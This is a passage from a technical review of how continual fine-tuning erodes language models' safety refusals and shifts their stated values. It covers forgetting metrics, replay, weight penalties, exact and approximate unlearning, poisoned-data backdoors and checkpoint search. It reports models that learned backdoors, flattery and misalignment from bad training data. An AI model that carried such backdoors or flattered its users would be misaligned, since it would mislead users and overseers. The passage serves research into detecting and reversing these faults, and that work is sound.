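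*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the current score with the best earlier one. If accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as training continues, this measure of forgetting is 0.3, while the older comparison gives 0.2.

For safety training, the old task is refusing harmful requests. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers, and use another model to judge the responses. Repeating the test after each update is also a rough form of tracing, because it shows which update to investigate.

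### Harmless data and lost refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training and that as few as ten adversarial examples can break it. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues tried to identify which harmless examples weaken safety training. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on one new task. The model answered 66.0% of harmful requests after learning math problems, but 6.2% after learning to classify movie reviews.

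In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. The attack success rate rose in every order, from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order of the datasets. The science questions added 4.6 percentage points when they came first, but 12.9 or 21.7 points when they came last. A developer who had tested the science data on the original model would have badly underestimated its effect when it came last.

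The same training also made Llama much less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. It originally refused 72.4% of a set of these requests, but after training in three of the orders, it refused an average of 11.1%. A loss of refusals can therefore be damage or improvement, depending on which requests the model stops refusing.

### Short answers and large gradients

Bach and colleagues used Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, to find out which examples weaken refusals most. They measured the size of each example's gradient on the original model, then fine-tuned fresh copies of it on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways.

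| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients mostly had short answers. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with moderate gradients and 201.7 for those with small ones. Many were classification tasks. A chatbot usually writes at length, so a one-word target answer differs from what it would normally write and produces a large loss, whatever the subject.

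It is less clear why terse answers weaken refusals. Bach and colleagues think these examples pull the model back toward its pretrained state, undoing some of its post-training. The outputs of models trained on them did move closer to those of the pretrained model, but the gradients pointed only weakly in that direction, and only in parts of the final layer. There is another possible explanation. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Very short answers contain little else, so training on them might be especially disruptive.

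As in Nautiyal's reinforcement learning experiment, gradient size is not specific to any one habit, since the ranking does not take refusals into account. It is therefore a poor way to trace a particular habit, but reasonable for limiting unintended changes in general.

### The selection rule and its cost

Bach and colleagues turned this finding into a filter. For each batch, the filter calculates every example's loss and drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then calculates a separate gradient for each remaining example and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, up to 20% of the original batch. Suppose a batch has ten examples and the filter drops two because of their loss. If the other eight have gradients of size 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 15 and 40, the median is 4.5, and the model trains on the examples with sizes 4 and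 5.

They tested the filter on three models, each trained on Dolly, math, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the training stages. O-LoRA is an existing method that keeps each task's adapter from overlapping with earlier ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
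| Random 20% | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The filter did much better than the random 20%, which is the fairest comparison because training on less data already reduces drift. Its lead over O-LoRA is less certain because the rates varied widely from stage to stage. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals best, but it lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing those with moderate gradients.

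On Qwen3-4B, the filter also reduced average forgetting on the old tasks from 18.5 points to 4.3. Part of this improvement came from the filtered model having learned less, since it scored 69.9 on math right after the math training, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model. But its final math score was still higher, at 61.8 compared with 40.4.

The filter takes 51% more computation than ordinary training because it calculates gradients for individual examples. One pass through Dolly took 21.6 minutes instead of 14.4. O-LoRA added only about 3%. Examples with large gradients tend to have short answers, so a developer might first try filtering by answer length, which takes almost no computation.

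Gradient clipping is a simpler alternative that caps the size of each update without removing any examples. It reduced Qwen2.5's rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. This test isn't decisive, because their optimizer, AdamW, already adjusts its updates to the size of recent gradients.

### When expressed values move

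In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances on contested topics, rather than their refusals, through post-training. They adapted their questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Early in supervised fine-tuning, models shifted toward neutral answers when trained on WildChat and toward supportive answers when trained on Alpaca. These shifts matched the training data, in which 72.3% of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive.

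GPT-4o labeled these stances, and its labels seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of a much larger sample.

Preference training usually changed the stances less. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, the probability of a supportive stance on immigration rose by 0.11 with PPO, 0.02 with DPO and 0.18 with SimPO, a variant that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems to understate the change on some topics. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, while WildChat's largest reported effect on immigration was 0.38.

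They suspected that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take similar stances. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. Preference training can therefore change a model's values when the preferred and rejected answers express different values. This fits the OLMo 2 case, where training on pairs that ranked compliance above refusal made the model comply with harmful requests.

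The comparison between algorithms is harder to interpret because the learning rate for DPO was 20 times that of the other two. The timing is still useful for tracing drift. If stances move in the first tenth of a fine-tuning run, a developer should save checkpoints most often at the start of each update.

### Replay and weight penalties

Developers have two main ways to limit forgetting. Replay mixes stored examples of the old behavior into the new training data. A weight penalty instead makes it costly to change the weights that the old behavior depends on. The best-known version, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimizes

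$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ measures the weight's importance and is computed from the average squared gradient on the old task. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for more important weights and for weights that have moved further.

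Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task's loss, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$ for each, pulls both toward 1. With $\lambda = 1$, each weight settles at $1/(1+F_i)$, where $F_i$ is its importance. A weight with importance 4 moves only to 0.2, while one with importance 0.1 moves to 0.91. If both had the average importance of 2.05, both would stop at 0.33, which would protect the first weight less and hold back the second for little benefit. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that an equal penalty on every weight kept a network from learning new tasks properly.

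Alssum and colleagues compared the two approaches on LLaMA2-7B. The replay method that performed best overall in their comparison, dark experience replay, stores safety prompts with the old model's scores for each possible next token and trains the new model to reproduce those scores.

| Method | Attack success after math | Attack success after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% | 20.7 |
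| Replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 8.5 |

Replay needed only 250 stored examples for math and 500 for code. EWC protected refusals less than replay and badly hurt the model's coding. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, EWC halved the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5, but on Llama it barely helped on one test and did slightly worse than no protection on another. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that gradients on the old task are close to zero at the end of training. EWC's importance estimates can therefore be close to zero too, which makes its penalties for changing weights very weak.

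However, Chen and colleagues note that EWC's penalty needs no stored examples, whereas replay requires storage and raises privacy concerns when the old examples contain user data.

### Effects on tracing and reversal

Both methods reduce the drift that has to be undone, but they affect an investigation differently. Replay uses the same stored examples in every update, and these may cancel the effect of harmful new data. If a developer later changes the stored examples, drift could appear during an update whose new data is no worse than before, so the logs need to record the replayed examples too. The developer can also use the stored examples to test whether the old behavior remains and to retrain the model if it disappears.

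A penalty shows which important weights have moved, but not which examples moved them. It also makes past lessons fade faster. In the one-number model from the first section, the lessons 1, 1 and 0 took the weight to 0.375, and the first lesson's influence was 0.125. Suppose a penalty also pulls the weight toward its starting value of 0, half as strongly as the lessons pull it. The weight then goes to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.156. Without the first lesson it would end at 0.125, so that lesson's influence falls to 0.031. The penalty weakens a bad lesson without anyone having to identify it, but it weakens good lessons just as much.

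Monitoring a model's internal activations can't safely replace testing its behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in Mistral's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Unprotected fine-tuning and training on stored refusals rotated this direction by similar amounts, with cosine similarities to the original of 0.737 and 0.718, respectively. But the attack success rate rose to 69.6% after unprotected fine-tuning and fell to 1.0% after training on stored refusals.

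### Whether an anchor blocks wanted changes

A method that ties a model to its past behavior may also preserve its faults. Chaudhry and colleagues call the general problem intransigence, a model's inability to learn something new, and they expect it to grow as protection against forgetting gets stronger. In *Value Drifts*, for example, PPO penalized departures from the model's earlier outputs and left its stances almost unchanged, even when the data clearly favored one side. The stances changed more when the penalty was weaker.

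Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the best test of this objection because they tested two forms of replay separately. One trained the model to match the original model's outputs on 500 stored prompts. The other trained it on written answers to the same prompts, of which 350 were refusals of harmful requests and 150 were helpful answers to harmless ones. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

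| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Match old outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Train on written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The objection largely holds for matching old outputs. Mistral kept most of its willingness to help with harmful requests, and Llama kept its excessive refusals. Choosing the prompts carefully didn't prevent this, because the researchers had stored only prompts that the original model already handled well.

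The models still learned the new tasks with the anchor in place. Mistral's final code scores, for instance, were between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. The anchor also didn't block an explicit correction. When the training combined matching with written answers, Mistral's attack success rate still fell to 7.1%, but the correction also made it refuse 60.5% of the harmless requests. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the stored set lowered that refusal rate by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

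The choice of anchor also matters for a model that keeps learning. Chaudhry and colleagues' version of EWC saves storage by tying the model to its weights after the most recent task. Each version stays close to the previous one, but small changes can still add up, as they could if Cursor compared each version of Composer only with the one before. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always matched the original model, which prevents this gradual drift but keeps the original's faults. A developer who uses a fixed anchor therefore needs to revise it after each deliberate correction, or later updates may pull the model back toward the behavior the correction was meant to remove.

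## Exact removal: replaying training without the offending data

Stored examples and weight penalties limit drift before it happens. Once bad data has changed the weights, the most thorough repair is to train the model again without that data. Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen data from a trained model, and it is exact if the result matches a model that never trained on the data. Most exact methods save time by repeating only part of the training, starting from a saved checkpoint. (Researchers often call this replay too, although it differs from mixing stored examples into new training data.)

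### What an exact result has to match

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines exact unlearning by comparing probability distributions over models. If $D$ is the data to keep and $d$ the data to remove, unlearning is exact when training on both and then unlearning $d$ gives the same distribution of models as training on $D$ alone. Evidence of this has to come from the training procedure rather than the finished weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

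This standard comes from privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Bourtoule and colleagues note that it is stricter than repairing a poisoned model requires, because undoing the harm is enough. The same is true of most value drift. But exact removal has an advantage for drift because the developer doesn't need a test that recognizes every trace of the habit. Liu and colleagues' corrected models scored as neutral but still behaved differently under pressure, whereas a model that never trained on the partisan data would have no traces of it.

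Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, but training Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls full retraining computationally prohibitive for modern language models.

### Ten shards and one deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, limits how much of the system each example can affect. It splits the data into shards, trains one model on each without sharing updates between models, and combines their predictions by majority vote. With ten equal shards, deleting one example means retraining one model on a tenth of the data, which takes about a tenth as long as retraining on all of it.

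SISA also divides each shard into slices. A model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, with a checkpoint saved before each slice is added. With four slices, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total. Deleting an example from the last slice requires repeating only the last stage, which takes 4 units, while deleting one from the first slice requires repeating all four stages, which takes 10. The average over the four slices is 7.5 units. Retraining all ten models would take 100 units, so SISA reduces the work for one deletion 25-fold at best and about 13-fold on average.

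The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. If $k$ deletions fall at random on ten shards, the expected number of affected shards is

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^k),$$

which is 6.5 for ten deletions and 9.6 for thirty. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests with 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

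Drift caused by thousands of scattered conversations would affect every shard. SISA would help more if the developer had grouped the data by likely cause of drift, such as by keeping each week's feedback together. Bourtoule and colleagues do something similar for privacy, placing data that people are likely to withdraw where removing it requires little retraining.

SISA is poorly suited to a single large language model. A model trained on a tenth of the data is usually weaker, and voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining for 39 deletions, and top-five accuracy (how often the right answer was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA then cannot remove the pretraining data.

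Voting is also designed for choosing among labels, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace it for other tasks. For generating data, for example, it pooled samples from all the models. If ten chatbots write ten different essays, voting can't usefully combine them. Averaging the models' probabilities for each next token is possible, but every answer would then require running all ten.

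*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee holds when deletion requests don't depend on the trained models, but that requests made in response to the models require shards drawn independently of one another. A developer investigating drift makes the second kind of request, because they choose what to delete based on how the model behaves. This is probably a bigger problem for privacy than for drift, since the models that aren't retrained still never trained on the deleted examples.

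### Replaying a logged run

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) keeps a single model and logs its training in enough detail to repeat it. For each small batch, the software records the random seed, the learning rate, the optimizer step and whether the batch completes an update. A separate file lists the examples in each batch, in order. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, these records took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

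To remove some examples, the software returns to the last checkpoint from before any of them appeared and replays the log from there. It replaces each removed example with a zero-weight dummy, so the remaining examples keep their positions, seeds and learning rates. The loss must be a sum over examples, because with an average, removing one example would change the weight of the others. The software skips any update that consisted entirely of removed examples.

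Abdullah X then compared the result with a second run that still had the removed data in storage but gave it zero weight.

| Model | Weights | Data removed | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162 million | random 5% | 370 seconds | 311 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50 billion | 400 of 4,000 examples | 1,723 seconds | 1,715 seconds |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.78 billion | random 5% | 3,183 seconds | 3,136 seconds |

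Every weight was identical in all three cases, and so was the optimizer's internal state, which affects how the model would learn next. The match was also exact for three other sets of removed data on the smallest model. However, the two runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both in the same way.

Identical weights require strict conditions. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digit, and later training can amplify the difference. All the runs used a single graphics processor and the same software, number format and deterministic settings. When Abdullah X deleted the examples outright or repacked the rest into full batches, the final weights differed. Those runs also trained only on the data to be kept, so their weights are equally valid examples of what the model would have been without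 the removed data.

The table shows that replay saved almost no time. If the removed examples are scattered at random, one of them probably came early, and everything after it has to be repeated. With $m$ removed examples and a checkpoint at every step, the expected share of training to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

If the offending examples are scattered at random through training, replaying from the first one means repeating, on average, half the run for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. Removing 203 examples from late in the Pythia 160M run meant repeating only 41% of it. Exact replay is therefore much more practical for removing a bad batch from last week than a weak influence present all year.

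Removing data exactly also doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. The Llama model's scores on questions about the removed examples hardly changed. This is weak evidence about forgetting in general, because the learning rate was very low and Abdullah X had not measured whether the model learned those facts. But the drift will remain if the developer removes data that didn't cause it.

Nobody has shown that such a replay works across several processors, let alone for a commercial model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training on graphics processors in three regions, with code that Cursor's engineers could update during the run. Composer 2 sends each token to a few of its many specialized parts, called experts, and tiny numerical differences between the training and serving software can change which experts it uses. Cursor therefore records the experts used in each attempt and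 uses the same ones in training.

A developer who only wants to reverse drift could replay the logged training without matching every rounding error, but chance differences would then make the result harder to interpret. The habit Nautiyal planted, for example, varied greatly in strength from seed to seed. Reusing the logged seeds removes one source of this variation, although a small change early in training can still grow.

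### Adapters that can be switched off

Another approach confines each group of data to an adapter that the developer can later detach. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called S³T. It trains adapter weights in the model's last layer on the first slice of data, then freezes them and trains those in the next layer down on the first two slices, and so on. The adapter for slice 3 has trained on slices 1 to 3, so removing something from slice 2 means switching off the adapters for slice 2 and every later slice. This requires no training, but removing something from slice 1 disables every adapter.

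S³T therefore trains several copies in advance with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If slice 1 turns out to be bad, the last copy still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If slice 2 is bad as well, the third copy still has 3 and 4.

Training this way did little harm to performance. Llama 2 13B scored 51.6 on a general knowledge test, compared with 51.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. In tests of repeated deletions on small image classifiers, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T to process 1,000 requests, and full retraining took 25 times as long. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

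A system that learns from live use gets its data in chronological order. If each month's adapter builds on the earlier ones and February's data is bad, switching off February's adapter and all later ones returns the system to its state at the end of January. The developer could train other copies with the months rearranged, but this multiplies the amount of training, and the March data would still come from a model that had learned from February.

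*FlexOlmo* (2025) trains an expert independently on each private dataset and combines the experts in one model, without stacking them on one another. Data owners can withdraw their data at any time by having their expert removed, and the model still works without further training. The combined model was on average 41% better than the expert trained only on public data.

Such a design would also make drift much easier to trace. Switching off one expert shows how the model behaves without that expert's data, so checking ten groups of data takes ten tests and no retraining. If two groups had produced the same habit, switching off either one might change little, but testing all 45 pairs would still be feasible. However, experts trained in isolation can't build on what the others have learned, which is much of the point of continual learning.

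### Storing and searching a year of checkpoints

All of these repairs except switching off an adapter require the right checkpoint. The fastest pace Cursor has described for Composer is one checkpoint every five hours, or 1,752 a year. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so at two bytes per weight, one copy takes 2.08 terabytes and a year of copies would take about 3.6 petabytes.

That figure is an upper estimate for the weights. Cursor found that the difference between successive versions of Composer 2 compresses to "a handful of gigabytes" per training step, and it sends these differences to its servers to update the weights. If each checkpoint differed from the last by 5 gigabytes, storing a year of checkpoints would take about 11 terabytes, including one full copy. The total could be several times higher, since a five-hour cycle may include several steps.

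A rollback needs only the weights, but an exact replay also needs the optimizer's state. Composer 2's optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, so storing them at the same precision would triple the 3.6 petabytes. These averages probably compress less well than the weights, because they change at every step. A developer could save the optimizer's state less often and accept a longer replay.

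With a full set of checkpoints, a developer can quickly find when a sudden change began. The developer first tests the checkpoint from the middle of the year. If it already shows the habit, the change came earlier; otherwise it came later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 11 tests narrow 1,752 checkpoints down to one.

The search works only if the change happened once and persisted, and if every test gives the right answer. If a habit appeared, faded and came back, the search might find either appearance. If each test is right 95% of the time, the chance that all 11 are right is only 57%, so it is worth repeating tests with close results.

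Gradual drift is a bigger problem. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at the start of the year, and each update lowers the rate by 0.01 percentage points. By the end of the year, after about 1,800 updates, it refuses about 77%. If a developer looks for the first checkpoint below 90%, the search ends at the 501st update. If the threshold is 85%, it ends at the 1,001st. Neither update did more damage than the others. The developer can tell that the drift is gradual by testing the neighboring checkpoints, which behave almost identically.

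Testing one checkpoint a week would take 52 tests but show how the decline progressed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that regular thorough audits would take a lot of resources, so a company might run a short test weekly and a full one only when the short test shows a change. Steady drift also leaves no obvious checkpoint to restore, because going back further recovers more refusals but loses more of what the model has learned.

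### Data that the changed model produced

The definition of exact unlearning treats the rest of the data as fixed. That makes sense when one person withdraws a medical record, because the other patients' records would have been the same. But in live training like Composer's, a bad update affects the data used in every later update. As Rege showed, replaying the log without the bad batch therefore doesn't produce the model that would have existed if the batch had never been used.

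Suppose the 1,000th of 1,752 updates taught a model to flatter users. The remaining 752 batches then contain flattering answers and the approval they received. A replay that leaves out only the 1,000th batch still trains on these, and may well teach the flattery again. Something similar probably happened when GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit from fine-tuning data that earlier models had written.

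A proper removal therefore has to include everything derived from the bad batch, including the changed model's answers, any fine-tuning examples chosen from them, and any reward model trained on users' reactions to them. Bourtoule and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they considered training a model to weigh the votes of the models trained on each shard. They decided against it, partly because deleting data could then require retraining that model too.

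To find derived data, a developer needs to know which version of the model produced each example. Cursor already labels some of Composer 2's training attempts with the model version, so it can resume training after a crash. But taken literally, the rule removes everything the changed model wrote, which is all the data after the 1,000th update. That leaves nothing to replay, so exact removal becomes an ordinary rollback.

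Removing only the later answers that show the habit would keep more data, but the removal would no longer be exact. The experiments on phantom transfer suggest that a filter can also miss answers that pass on a trait without showing it. A more promising compromise might be to have an earlier checkpoint answer the users' requests again, a repair suggested by Google DeepMind's experiments. The new answers would have no user reactions attached, so the developer would need another way to score them. Some of the requests would also have been different if users had been talking to a different model.

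Reinforcement learning also makes replay harder. Jackson and colleagues keep Composer's training data as fresh as possible, but a replay reuses attempts from models that had learned the habit. The mismatch between those models and the one being retrained grows with each update, so a long replay might not produce a good model even if every logged answer looked harmless.

### Legal duties on records and updates

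Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers this kind of feedback in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must prevent biased outputs from shaping the system's later inputs, or make this as unlikely as they can, and must take measures to deal with any such feedback loops. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

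Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 8, 2026, changed the timetable. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general coding assistant like Composer would usually fall outside both groups.

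The duties also require much less than a replay needs. Article 12 concerns events while a system operates, so a company could comply without saving the order of its training data, its random seeds or its old checkpoints. Article 15(4) doesn't say which measures are enough. Technical standards should eventually help clarify this, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

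Privacy law can discourage keeping such records. If a user asks a company to erase their data, every checkpoint trained on that data may still be influenced by it. Abdullah X points out that leaving examples out of a replay doesn't remove them from backups or old checkpoints, and that the list of example identifiers may itself be sensitive. A company that keeps a year of checkpoints for rollbacks therefore has more places to check when it receives an erasure request.

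In the United States, the main rules for planned updates concern medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan can specify how a device will retrain and which tests each update must pass, but it doesn't authorize unintended changes such as value drift.

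## Approximate removal: unlearning poisoned data and training the old behavior back

An exact replay needs a complete log and an old checkpoint. A developer who lacks either, or lacks the computing power for a replay, can start from the changed model and adjust its weights to make it behave as if it had never been trained on the bad data. Researchers call this approximate unlearning. It takes much less computation than retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the bad data's influence is gone, so the developer has to test for what remains.

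### Raising the loss on the bad data

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step and raises the loss on the data to forget. Used alone, it soon ruins the model, so most methods also keep lowering the loss on data worth keeping. A common version, gradient difference, minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the good data holds the model in place.

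In the one-number model, the lessons 1, 1 and 0 took the weight to 0.375, and leaving out the first lesson would have given 0.25, which is the target. Reversing that lesson once takes the weight to 0.0625, well past the target, and reversing it again takes it to −0.41. The steps grow because the loss gets steeper as the weight moves away from 1. Adding the other two lessons as data to keep can stop this, but the result depends on $\lambda$. If $L_{\text{keep}}$ is their average loss, the weight settles at 0 when $\lambda$ is 2, at 0.25 when it is 3, and at 0.33 when it is 4, so a developer would have to know the target already to know to choose 3.

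Georgiev, Park and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real networks. A perfect method would raise the loss on each example only to the level it would have in a retrained model. Developers don't know those levels, and examples reach them at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. If $r$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, NPO minimizes the average of

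$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies each gradient ascent step by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.54 when the answer has become 22,000 times less likely, so NPO can also overshoot a long way.

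In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tried gradient difference and NPO on two small language models that had learned invented facts. The goal was to reduce accuracy on some of these facts to 15% or less without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 20%. Gradient difference never met this goal on either model, and NPO met it only in some runs.

### Poisoned data as a test

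Deliberately poisoned data makes a good test of unlearning because researchers know which examples are bad and what they do to the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 that judged movie reviews, and usually poisoned 1.5% of the training data.

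No method worked against every attack. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after an attack that lowered its overall accuracy. SCRUB trains the model to stay close to the original model on good data and move away from it on bad data.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 81.67% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 87.71% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71.20% |
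| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.90% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% |
| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89.24% |

Three of the five repairs left the model worse than the poison had, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance. Continuing to train on the clean data worked best, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images. Overall accuracy stayed high despite these failures, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed them.

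The team also looked for traces that don't affect behavior. They added random noise to some training inputs, ran each unlearning method, and measured whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. They found traces after every method, although most had passed a standard privacy test, which checks whether the loss on a deleted example is suspiciously low.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison is hard to remove. Poison seems to move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. It also seems to move them in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. Suppose the clean data determines only the first of two weights and the poison has shifted the second. The clean data's gradient along the second weight is zero, so no amount of training on clean data will undo the shift. The team checked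 these explanations on much simpler models, so the explanations are plausible but not established for language models.

Later work mostly agrees with the negative result. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for image classifiers, also assumes that the developer has identified the poison. It finds that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. A developer therefore can't yet pick a method and expect it to remove an unfamiliar fault.

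### Knowing only some of the bad data

A developer investigating drift will rarely have a full list of the bad examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the developer has found only a fraction of them. In one experiment, they put a small white patch in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images the same class label. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class, a hidden response known as a backdoor.

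Retraining from scratch without 80% of the poisoned images did not remove the backdoor. About 500 of the dataset's 50,000 images were poisoned, so about 100 remained, which was enough for the model to learn the backdoor again. Exact removal of the known poisoned data can therefore reproduce the fault if some poisoned data has not been found.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) did much better. It uses gradients to estimate how important each weight is, much as EWC does, then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. This probably worked because every poisoned image contained the same patch, so a few of them were enough to locate the weights that responded to it.

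However, SSD also lowered the model's overall accuracy, and it failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the images in two easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a modified version of SSD that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The failure on swapped labels is more worrying for value drift, because the weights that confuse cats with dogs are presumably the ones the model needs to tell them apart. The weights behind flattery may be just as hard to separate from those behind ordinary politeness.

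### Training on good data

Further training has repaired emergent misalignment surprisingly easily. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes retraining a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 small training steps on secure code, about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. When the retraining used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps.

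Lost refusals can return just as quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples restored refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 restored them after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4.1, both fine-tuned to write database queries, recovered fully after training on a single safety example, with no loss of skill.

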